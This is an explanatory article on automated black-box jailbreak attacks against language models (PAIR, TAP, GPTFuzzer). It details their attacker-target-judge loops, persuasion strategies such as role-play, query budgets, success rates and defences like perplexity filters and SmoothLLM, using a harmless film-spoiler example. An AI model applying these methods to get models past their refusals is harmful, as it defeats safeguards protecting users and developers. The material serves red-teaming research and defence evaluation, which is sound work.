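# PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer: automated black-box jailbreak attacks on language models and how they compare with prompt templates

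## What is a black-box jailbreak attack?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. In a black-box jailbreak attack, the attacker searches for such prompts by sending text, reading the reply and trying again, without access to the model's internals. People did this by hand from the first days of ChatGPT and shared the results on social media. In 2023, three research teams used a second language model to automate much of this work. Their methods are PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) and GPTFuzzer, and researchers still use them as baselines when they test a model, a defence or a new attack.

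### Why models refuse, and why refusals fail

A language model learns from internet text, which includes a lot of material that companies don't want a public chatbot to repeat. Developers therefore train the model further, typically on human preferences between answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that this often gives the model a refusal mechanism, meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

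Developers have partly disclosed which requests those are. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults that users and the businesses building on a model can override. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the business's, which take priority over the user's. Askell and Carlsmith describe a similar arrangement for Anthropic's models in *Claude’s Constitution*, which lists hard constraints and gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, businesses and users.

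As a running example, suppose a cinema chain builds an assistant on a commercial model and writes in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, that it must never reveal the ending of a certain film. When a customer asks how the film ends, the assistant politely refuses. If the customer then tries another wording and the assistant describes the last scene, the customer has jailbroken it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes a close parallel, a maths tutor whose developer forbids it to give students the full solution. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the ideal reply offers a hint instead.

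The cinema's rule is an instruction, whereas most of the research concerns harms that developers train models to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classes both instructions and trained refusals as restrictions that a jailbreak can circumvent, but there is no reason to expect the same success rates for both.

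The usual explanation of why refusals fail comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for safety, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. A customer tries this by asking the cinema assistant to play a critic famous for discussing endings. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training is much narrower than the model's first round of training, so it doesn't cover many of the abilities the model learned there. For example, the model may be able to read a question in an obscure cipher without having been trained to refuse one.

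To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle and ran them against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from the developers' own red teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it), which the safety training should therefore have covered. The attacks succeeded on all 32. Those models are long out of date, but the second weakness isn't specific to them. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every situation in real use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same gap by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

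### Attacker, target and judge

An automated attack has three roles. The target model is the one under attack, here the cinema assistant. The attacker model writes the prompts. The judge reads each reply and decides whether it counts as a jailbreak, which here means giving away the ending. A judge can be a language model, a smaller classifier or a person, and its mistakes directly affect the results.

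Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR, state the task as a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

The notation $R \sim q_T(P)$ means that the reply $R$ is drawn at random from $q_T(P)$, the target model $T$'s probability distribution over all possible replies to the prompt $P$. The target writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can fail once and work a minute later. In their experiments, Chao and colleagues suppressed most of this variation by setting the target's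 temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero.

The formula doesn't include the request. In PAIR, each run has a fixed objective, such as getting the ending of this particular film, which is used both to write the prompts and to judge the replies. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark with the same first author, includes the goal $G$ in the condition: $\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$. This version is arguably cleaner, because a reply that spoils some other film is not a success. It also specifies that $P$ can be any sequence of tokens, of any length. Nobody can search all of these sequences, and a yes or no from the judge gives little idea of where to look next. Much of the difference between attacks is in what they use to guide the search.

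A black-box attacker can only send prompts to a model and see what it returns, as is the case for anyone attacking a closed commercial model from outside. A white-box attacker also has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can use them to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. Vassilev and colleagues place gray-box attacks in between, and note that query access varies, since some services return token probabilities along with the text. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer use only the text. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), who introduced TAP in *Tree of Attacks*, are interested in black-box attacks in large part because a successful one shows that keeping a model's details secret, as companies commonly do, doesn't protect it.

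The early papers compare their attacks with a white-box attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. GCG leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments. The suffix is meant to make the reply open with agreement, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. To find it, GCG minimises $-\log p(x^{*} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $x^{*}$ is the agreeable opening. It uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to find promising token swaps. It then tests a batch of 512, keeps the best and repeats the step 500 times. That makes about 256,000 queries per request, against at most 90 for PAIR in the experiments of Chao and colleagues.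 This comparison somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, because a GCG query is a pass through a model the attacker controls, not a message to somebody else's chatbot, and a finished suffix can transfer, meaning that it also works on models it was not built for. With a handful of suffixes built on open models, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of requests, but from Claude 2 on only 2.1%. The suffixes look like nonsense, so they are easy to catch with a filter that flags improbable text. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) still uses GCG as its baseline, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes it as extremely compute-intensive.

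### One prompt per request, or one template for many

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer all produce readable prompts that a person might have written. They differ in how many requests each prompt is meant to work for.

PAIR and TAP work on one request at a time. The attacker model asks the cinema assistant how a film ends, reads the refusal and tries again with a different approach. If the attack succeeds, it produces a prompt about that film, and it starts again for the next one. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly a single chain within TAP, which tries several rewrites at each step and drops the unpromising ones.

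GPTFuzzer looks for jailbreak templates. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines a jailbreak template as a fixed text with a slot for a question, which is whatever the attacker wants answered. Inserting the question into the slot gives the jailbreak prompt. Against the cinema assistant, a template might be a framing story with a blank for the film's title. An attacker with a good template could go through the whole catalogue at one message per film. Used like this, a template is a static attack, because it does not react to the target's replies.

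GPTFuzzer finds its templates by iterative search. It starts from templates that people wrote, alters one, tries it on the target, keeps it if it works, and repeats until it has used up its allowance of queries. PAIR is also iterative, but GPTFuzzer's search produces reusable text. This makes it hard to compare how many queries the two methods need, because GPTFuzzer can spread the queries from one search over every later request, while PAIR has to search again each time.

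### Success rates and budgets

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge reports a jailbreak. If an attacker goes after the endings of ten films and gets six, the rate is 60%. Some studies divide by attempts instead, and the difference can be enormous: if those six endings took 200 messages and each came from a single successful message, the rate per attempt is 3%. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate over test cases. For $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ meant to elicit a behaviour $y$,

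$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply, $T$ now stands for the number of tokens the target generates, and $c$ is 1 if a classifier finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 if not. $T$ looks like a technicality. But Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the string-matching judges of earlier work, the choice of $T$ alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed it at 512. The PAIR experiments used 150.

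The query budget is the largest number of prompts an attack may send to the target. A success rate means little without it, since an attacker with more tries will generally find more jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues also report queries per success, which can make a hard target look easy because it averages only the successful runs. PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success on Claude Instant 1.2 and 23.7 on GPT-4, but it succeeded on only 3 of 100 requests for Claude, compared with 48 for GPT-4. If we also count the failed runs, at the full 90 queries each, PAIR needed about 2,900 queries per jailbreak on Claude and about 120 on GPT-4.

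The requests themselves mostly come from a few shared sets:

- AdvBench, from the GCG paper, has 500 harmful strings for the target to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. With the behaviours, any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.
- HarmBench has 510 behaviours in seven areas, from cybercrime to harassment. Of these, 110 involve an image, and another 100 come with a passage of context that makes the answer hard to find with a search engine.
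- JBB-Behaviors, the set in JailbreakBench, has 100 behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each has a harmless partner on the same topic.

The harmless requests paired with the harmful ones help detect models that look safe only because they refuse too much. A cinema assistant that wouldn't even name the film's director would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The sets also overlap, since 45 of the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors come from AdvBench or from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, so similar results on two of the sets are weaker confirmation than they appear.

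### Who runs these attacks

Developers run these attacks to find a model's weaknesses before release. Human testers can do this too, often with more imagination, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual red teaming cannot cover the range of situations a chat model will meet. Yu and colleagues add that testers must repeat the work for every new model version. Automation is cheap by comparison. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and less than three cents to find a jailbreak on Vicuna, a small open model.

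Evaluators want a test they can repeat on many models under the same conditions. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the early users of JailbreakBench. Vassilev and colleagues say such automated assessments can help inform decisions about how far to trust a model, but they warn that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

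Some developers defend a model by training it on attacks directly, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) considers HarmBench especially valuable for this back-and-forth between attack and safety training. Others put a filter around an existing model and measure how many attacks get through. JailbreakBench stores prompts found by PAIR and other attacks, so replaying them against a new filter takes very little work. But those prompts come from attacks on undefended models, and Chao and colleagues point out in the JailbreakBench paper that they give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do by adapting to the filter.

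## How does PAIR rewrite a prompt until the target complies?

PAIR has an attacker model chat with the target model, and only the attacker sees the earlier messages. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which a con artist persuades people to give away what they should protect and changes the story if the first one fails.

### The loop

A system prompt gives the attacker model its task, the objective, a format for its answers and some examples. The history $C$ starts empty. Each round then has four steps:

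1. The attacker model reads the history and writes a candidate prompt, $P \sim q_A(C)$.
2. The target model replies to it, $R \sim q_T(P)$.
3. The judge scores the pair, $S = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)$.
4. If the score indicates a jailbreak, PAIR returns $P$ and stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, reply and score to the history, $C \leftarrow C + [P,R,S]$, and begins another round, up to a maximum of $K$.

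The target receives only $P$, not $C$. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so earlier refusals don't affect the target's next reply, and anyone can reuse a successful prompt in a fresh chat without the failed attempts that led to it. Multi-turn attacks, by contrast, lead the target through a series of messages.

How much information $S$ gives the attacker depends on the judge. In the published algorithm, the score only indicates whether the attempt worked, but the attacker's instructions refer to a rating from 1 to 10, where 10 is a complete jailbreak. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), which uses PAIR as a baseline, describes the ten-point version, with refinement continuing until the score reaches 10 or the rounds run out. Results reported for "PAIR" in two papers may therefore come from attackers that received different amounts of information.

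In each round the attacker writes a critique of the last attempt, then a new prompt. The critique, which Chao and colleagues call the improvement, is a few sentences on why the attempt failed and what to change. The order matters because language models often do better on a task when they write out some reasoning before the answer. In the first round the improvement is blank because there is no earlier attempt to assess.

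In the July 2024 version of the paper, PAIR uses three system prompts for the attacker, each based on a different kind of persuasion. Role-play frames the request around a fictional scene or character. A logical appeal presents answering as reasonable, and an appeal to authority presents the request as backed by a respectable person or institution.

Suppose the objective is to make the cinema assistant reveal how a film ends, and the attacker is using role-play. Its first prompt asks the assistant to play a critic discussing the last scene. The assistant refuses, and the judge gives a 1. The attacker concludes that the prompt asked for the ending too openly, so in the second round it requests a short dialogue between two ushers who have just watched the film. The assistant writes one, but the ushers only talk about how moving the final minutes were, and the judge gives a 3. The attacker notes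 that the assistant accepted the fiction but left out the plot. In the third prompt, it gives the ushers a reason to discuss the plot by having one of them miss the end and want to know what happened to the hero. The other usher tells him, the judge gives a 10, and PAIR returns the third prompt. A yes-or-no judge would have marked the second round as a failure, although the attacker could still have seen from the reply that it wasn't a refusal.

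### Streams, rounds and the power of repetition

Each such conversation is called a stream. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each with its own history and at most $K$ rounds, so the query budget is $N \times K$. The attacker gets more chances to refine one line of attack when $K$ is larger, and more fresh starts when $N$ is larger. The July 2024 experiments used 30 streams of 3 rounds, which gives the limit of 90 queries per request.

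The streams differ because the attacker model runs at a temperature of one, which makes its writing vary. The target runs at a temperature of zero, so sending it the same prompt again would achieve little. PAIR's repeated attempts therefore mostly use newly written prompts.

Ninety tries is a lot, even for an attacker that learns nothing. If each query succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ queries is

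$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.03$ and $n = 90$, this comes to about 94%. So an attack could have a reported success rate above 90% without using any feedback, even if its prompts fail 97 times in 100.

That calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that 6% of prompts succeed for half the requests and none succeed for the other half. The average is still 3% per query, but the attack succeeds on just under 50% of requests, and further repetition would hardly raise that. We can't tell from a success rate at a fixed budget which case applies, or whether the attacker's rewriting helped.

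### What PAIR achieved

Later papers cite two versions of the PAIR paper, which report different numbers. The first, from October 2023, used 50 requests chosen from AdvBench to avoid its many duplicates (24 of the original 520 ask for instructions for building a bomb). Vicuna-13B was the attacker and GPT-4 was the judge, and a reply had to score 10 out of 10 to count as a jailbreak. The attack was allowed up to 60 queries, in 20 streams of 3 rounds. The July 2024 version used the 100 requests of JBB-Behaviors, with the open model Mixtral as attacker and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judge.

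| Target model | October 2023: success rate | October 2023: queries per success | July 2024: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 | 88% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | not in the test |
| Gemini Pro | not in the test | – | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 10% | 33.8 | 4% |
| Claude Instant (1.2 in 2024) | 6% | 28.0 | 3% |
| Claude 2 (2.1 in 2024) | 6% | 17.7 | 0% |

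Every model family that appears in both versions has a lower rate in the second, even though the attack had a larger budget. The requests, the attacker, the judge and some of the targets all changed, so the drop doesn't show that the models became safer. An appendix to the 2024 version reprints the 2023 results with the PaLM-2 column headed "Gemini", so a 72% rate quoted for Gemini may be the PaLM-2 result.

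The "twenty queries" in the paper's title is an average over successful runs only, and even that average rose above twenty for GPT-4 in the paper's later version. PAIR's low cost per jailbreak applies to Vicuna, the easiest target in the table.

Results differ much more between targets than between versions. On Llama-2, PAIR had a 10% success rate in 2023, while GCG, which had access to the model's weights, reached 54%. Chao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's extensive safety training protected it against readable prompts in particular. If so, a low score for PAIR is evidence only of resistance to readable prompts like PAIR's.

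In their 2023 experiments, Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 and tried them on the other models. They succeeded 60% of the time on Vicuna, 43% on GPT-3.5 and 27% on PaLM-2, but only 3% on Llama-2 and never on either Claude model. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred less often, succeeding 12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 6% on GPT-4 and 18% on PaLM-2. It seems useful to search on a harder target and reuse the prompts on an easier one.

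Chao and colleagues also argue that readable prompts transfer better than GCG's suffixes because they exploit weaknesses that models share. The evidence is weak. GCG suffixes built on Vicuna worked 10% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. With about 50 prompts for each method, PAIR's lead on each of these models was a single prompt. The gap was larger only on PaLM-2, where GCG's suffixes worked 6% of the time. The researchers add that companies may since have patched their models against GCG.

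### How much does the feedback help?

PAIR's distinctive feature is that the attacker reads the target's replies, so it matters whether reading them helps the attack succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, notes that one attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about what to try next or simply a larger search budget, and the same applies to PAIR.

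In their first version, Chao and colleagues tested conversations of up to 8 rounds, using 30 requests and GPT-3.5 as the target. Most jailbreaks came on the first or second query, and later rounds added fewer and fewer. In runs of more than 50 rounds, performance got worse because the attacker could get stuck in a loop, so they settled on many short streams.

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, got a similar result from a longer run against a harder target. They let PAIR continue for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, with Mixtral as the attacker, and it found only two more jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its total. They noticed that after a few refusals the attacker tended to drift away from the original request. In the cinema example, it might end up asking for the film's running time, which the assistant will give but which isn't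 what the original request was for.

The success rate per query would fall in later rounds even if the attacker were improving, because easy requests drop out early and leave a larger share of hard ones. So the decline doesn't prove that feedback is useless. A fair test has to compare a third attempt that uses feedback with a fresh first attempt at the same request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind made that comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper mainly about monitors that detect misuse. Their attacker had up to 10 turns. At each one it saw its earlier attempts, whether each had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. They ran it on 100 requests, 20 times each. For every request they counted the number of runs, $M$ out of $N = 20$, that succeeded on the first turn, and estimated how often $T$ independent first turns would have succeeded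 at least once:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{indep}} = 1 - \left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

For example, if one run in 20 succeeds on its first attempt, at least one of ten fresh starts should succeed about 40% of the time. In total over the 100 requests, fresh starts beat the adaptive attack at every depth above one, so either the feedback or building on a failed attempt was making the attacker worse.

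The researchers used AlphaEvolve, an automated optimiser, to improve the attacker's instructions. This raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but fresh starts still worked better than the adaptive version. The adaptive version did better only when they also showed the attacker three random successes and failures from other runs, and the margin was negligible. They went back to a single turn for their main experiments.

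Because it relies on only 20 runs, the formula underestimates on average how much repetition helps. A request with no first-turn successes in 20 runs gets an estimate of zero for any number of fresh starts, although its true chance may be a few percent.

This is the best available evidence on the question, but it doesn't test PAIR itself. The attacker and its instructions were different, the requests all concerned cyber misuse, and an attack had to get past a monitor as well as the target's own refusals to count as a success. The DeepMind researchers point out that their result doesn't contradict the PAIR paper, because Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with simple repetition. PAIR's usual settings also limit the harm that bad feedback could do, since 30 of the 90 queries start new streams and each stream gets at most two rewrites.

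Better feedback may help more. Sabbaghi and colleagues' attack measures how likely the target is to begin its reply by agreeing, and uses this to rank failed prompts that a yes-or-no judge would score the same. Against Llama-2-7B, it found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round, while PAIR found 11% of its own that late. But the attack needs the target's token probabilities, so an attacker with only black-box access can't run it directly on the target.

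### The attacker model and its instructions

The July 2024 version of the paper tests three attacker models with Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. In the first version, which used PaLM-2 as the target, Vicuna succeeded on 72% and GPT-3.5 on 58%, even though GPT-3.5 scores better on standard benchmarks. Chao and colleagues offer three possible reasons: Vicuna has weaker safeguards and so is more willing to use underhand methods, it may follow the system prompt more closely, and an experimenter has more control over the format of an open model's output. They had rejected Llama-2 as an attacker because it often refused even harmless requests. GPT-3.5 is more practical in one respect, because an attacker can run the whole method through paid interfaces, without a graphics processor.

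The choice of attacker model matters more on some targets than others. In experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, PAIR's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 20% with Vicuna as the attacker to 66% with Mixtral. They describe Vicuna as PAIR's standard attacker, which is true of the first version but not the second.

Chao and colleagues tested the attacker's instructions by removing parts of them. On PaLM-2 in the first version, leaving out the examples reduced success only from 72% to 70%, or one request out of 50, but raised the average number of queries per success from 14.6 to 21.3. The prompts also became more direct and less inventive. Leaving out the written improvement, in which the attacker reasons about its next prompt, reduced success to 56%. This reasoning seems to help, but the comparison doesn't test whether feedback works better than repetition, because the attacker could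 see the earlier replies in both conditions.

The July 2024 version also tests the same two omissions, but it lists the success rate of the default set-up as 88% in one table and 93% in another. Whatever the cause, a difference of about five points between two variants of PAIR is too small to support a strong conclusion.

Role-play produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, and the logical and authority approaches together added only six. This fits the theory of competing objectives. It also suggests that PAIR's prompts are less varied than three kinds of persuasion would imply, and that a developer who trained a model against role-play could prevent many of the jailbreaks PAIR finds.

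### Two defences

PAIR writes ordinary prose, so its prompts contain little of the strange text that some defences try to detect or disrupt. Chao and colleagues tested two such defences on Vicuna.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

which is low when each token is easy to predict from those before it. A GCG suffix scores very high, while a request for a dialogue between two ushers does not. The filter needs a threshold, and a common choice is the highest perplexity found among the plain, undisguised requests in the benchmark, so that none of those would trigger it.

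The second defence, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), alters the prompt. It builds on the finding that randomly replacing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix brought its success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's replies. A judge classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply from the larger group.

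The vote magnifies the effect of the changes. Suppose there are ten altered copies, and each succeeds or fails independently. If each copy has an 80% chance of working, a majority will work about 97% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, a majority will work about 5% of the time. A few typing errors therefore defeat an attack that depends on exact characters, but an attack that depends on meaning can survive them.

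The PAIR and SmoothLLM papers both report this test on Vicuna. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack and source | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| PAIR, Robey and colleagues | 82% | 47% | 81% |
| GCG, Chao and colleagues | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GCG, Robey and colleagues | 58% | 1% | 1% |

The numbers don't match exactly, even though all four SmoothLLM authors also worked on PAIR, but they show the same pattern. Both defences nearly eliminate GCG's successes, while SmoothLLM only halves PAIR's success rate and the perplexity filter barely lowers it.

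Results on other targets are less consistent. Robey and colleagues found that the perplexity filter cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 15%, almost as far as SmoothLLM did (12%). On GPT-4, the filter cut it only from 50% to 43%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 25%. PAIR writes new prompts for each target, so the ones that worked on GPT-3.5 may have had higher perplexity than those that worked on GPT-4.

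Running SmoothLLM with ten copies of a prompt takes ten times as many queries to the model, and the altered characters can also worsen the answers honest users get. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak avoided this kind of loss on a test of following instructions and gave similar protection against PAIR. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the protection from character changes against PAIR "moderate" and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

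Even the halved rate probably overstates SmoothLLM's protection against PAIR, because Chao and colleagues replayed prompts that PAIR had found on undefended Vicuna. Robey and colleagues tested an attack designed to beat SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary version, but that attack was adapted from GCG. An attacker running PAIR against the defended model could at least discard prompts that fail when SmoothLLM changes their characters and keep searching for ones that still work.

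## What do branching and pruning add in TAP?

TAP adds branching and pruning to PAIR to address two weaknesses that Mehrotra and colleagues saw in the older method. PAIR's parallel streams all start from an empty history, so many of their first prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Also, most of the prompts the attacker model wrote had drifted away from the original request. TAP addresses the repetition by branching, or writing several variations of each surviving prompt. It addresses the drift by pruning, or deleting prompts that look unpromising, which also saves queries when a prompt can be ruled out before it is sent.

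### The loop

TAP stores its attempts in a tree. Each node holds one prompt and the conversation that led to it, and the root holds the original request. Three numbers limit the tree's size: the branching factor $b$ is the number of variations per surviving prompt, the width $w$ is the largest number of prompts TAP keeps after a round, and the depth $d$ is the largest number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

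1. For every surviving prompt, the attacker model reads the history and writes $b$ variations, each after a short critique, as in PAIR.
2. A second model compares each variation with the original request and answers yes or no to whether they ask for the same information. TAP deletes the variations that don't.
3. The target replies to each remaining prompt, and the judge rates the reply from 1 to 10. If a reply gets a 10, TAP returns the prompt and stops.
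4. Otherwise, TAP adds each prompt, reply and score to the history of its own branch. It keeps the $w$ prompts with the highest scores and deletes the rest, breaking ties arbitrarily.

Two branches can have entirely different histories, so one can develop a role-play while another tries a different approach. In the main experiments, GPT-4 did both the off-topic check and the scoring.

If we set $b = 1$ and remove both kinds of pruning, TAP becomes a single PAIR stream. PAIR never uses the judge's score to decide which prompts to keep.

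Suppose TAP attacks the cinema assistant with $b = 4$ and $w = 10$. In the first round, the attacker writes four prompts, asking for a critic's account of the last scene, a dialogue between two ushers, a plot quiz with an answer key, and a summary of whether audiences liked the ending. The check deletes the prompt about audiences because the assistant could answer it fully without revealing how the film ends. TAP sends the other three. The assistant refuses to play the critic (a score of 1), writes a dialogue in which the ushers only say how moved they were (3), and writes a quiz that stops before the final act (4).

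No prompt scored 10, and TAP keeps up to ten prompts, so all three remain, including the one the assistant refused. In the second round the attacker writes four variations of each, twelve in all. If all twelve pass the check and none succeeds, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts. A PAIR stream would have written only one prompt in the first round. If that had been the question about audiences, PAIR would have used a query on it and left it in the history for the attacker to build on.

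Mehrotra and colleagues found that the attacker was up to 50% more likely to write an off-topic prompt when its previous prompt had been off-topic than when it had kept to the request.

### How many queries TAP sends

The most queries TAP can send in $d$ rounds is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b\cdot\min(b^{i},\,w)$$

because each round starts with at most $w$ prompts and produces $b$ variations of each. Mehrotra and colleagues used $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The first round can send 4 prompts and the second 16. TAP then cuts the tree to ten prompts, so each of the remaining eight rounds can send 40, which makes 340 in all. Mehrotra and colleagues quote the simpler bound $w \times b \times d$, or 400.

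The measured averages are far lower than the maximum. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP sent an average of 22.5 prompts per request, hardly more than the first two rounds allow, largely because it stops at its first success and most requests succeeded early. Early success can't explain the average of 66.4 on Llama-2, where TAP failed on 96% of requests. Its failed searches there averaged at most about 69 prompts, a fifth of the maximum. The off-topic check is probably the cause, since deleting a prompt in an early round also prevents TAP from generating any later prompts from it.

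These counts include only messages to the target. The attacker model still has to write every prompt that TAP throws away, and GPT-4 has to check it. Pruning therefore saves queries to the target partly by using other models more. This is useful when the target limits or monitors traffic, but the benefit is less clear for a developer testing its own model. Mehrotra and colleagues put the total cost with GPT-4 as the judge at under three dollars per request on each commercial target from GPT-4 upwards.

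Current implementations of TAP use different tree sizes. garak, an open-source program for testing language models, keeps the original branching factor of 4, width of 10 and depth of 10. *TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, defaults to a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 5. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) attacked recent Anthropic models with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. By the formula above, a search with either of these smaller trees sends at most 24 prompts, so "TAP" in a recent paper may mean a search limited to less than a tenth of the original maximum number of prompts.

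### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both attacks on the 50 AdvBench requests from the first version of the PAIR paper, again with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The average number of queries includes failed requests.

| Target model | TAP: success rate | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
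| Llama-2 | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP found more jailbreaks than PAIR on every target and sent fewer prompts on most targets. The gap in success rate was largest on GPT-4 Turbo, at 40 percentage points.

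TAP had a larger query budget than PAIR, though. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 queries there, so 60 was evidently its limit, while TAP could send 340. Mehrotra and colleagues chose TAP's settings to keep the number of queries similar, and on average it was, but TAP could make more than five times as many attempts on a difficult request.

TAP's higher query limit can't explain why it beat PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo. TAP averaged 22.5 queries per request, so at most 18 of the 50 requests can have needed more than 60, which was PAIR's limit. At least 24 of TAP's 42 successes therefore came within that limit, and probably many more, while PAIR had only 22 successes in total. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's average was nearly twice PAIR's limit, so we can't tell how much of the gap between TAP's 60% success rate and PAIR's 24% came from better search and how much from more tries.

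PAIR's results also differ from those in its original paper, despite the nominally identical set-up. Its success rate rose from 72% to 86% on PaLM-2, fell from 10% to zero on Llama-2, and hardly changed on GPT-4 (62% and 60%). Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the attacker's randomness, or changes to the target and judge models over time, may be responsible. If two runs of PAIR can differ by 14 points, TAP's 12-point lead on PaLM-2 is weak evidence that it is the better attack. Its leads on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are much harder to attribute to variation between runs.

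The query counts also differ, partly because Chao and colleagues averaged only the successful runs. On Vicuna, this seems to explain the whole difference. If the 6% of requests that failed used all 60 queries, the successful ones took about 11.8 each, close to the 11.9 in the PAIR paper. On GPT-4, the same calculation gives 26 queries per success, compared with 16.6 in the original, so PAIR did need more queries there in the new runs.

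A more serious problem is that GPT-4 both steered the search and scored the result. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an attack can score well without really succeeding if researchers evaluate it with the same measure it optimises. TAP stops as soon as the judge gives a 10, so a mistaken 10 counts as a success, and an attack that submits more replies to the judge has more chances of getting a mistaken 10. Mehrotra and colleagues put GPT-4's false positive rate at 13%.

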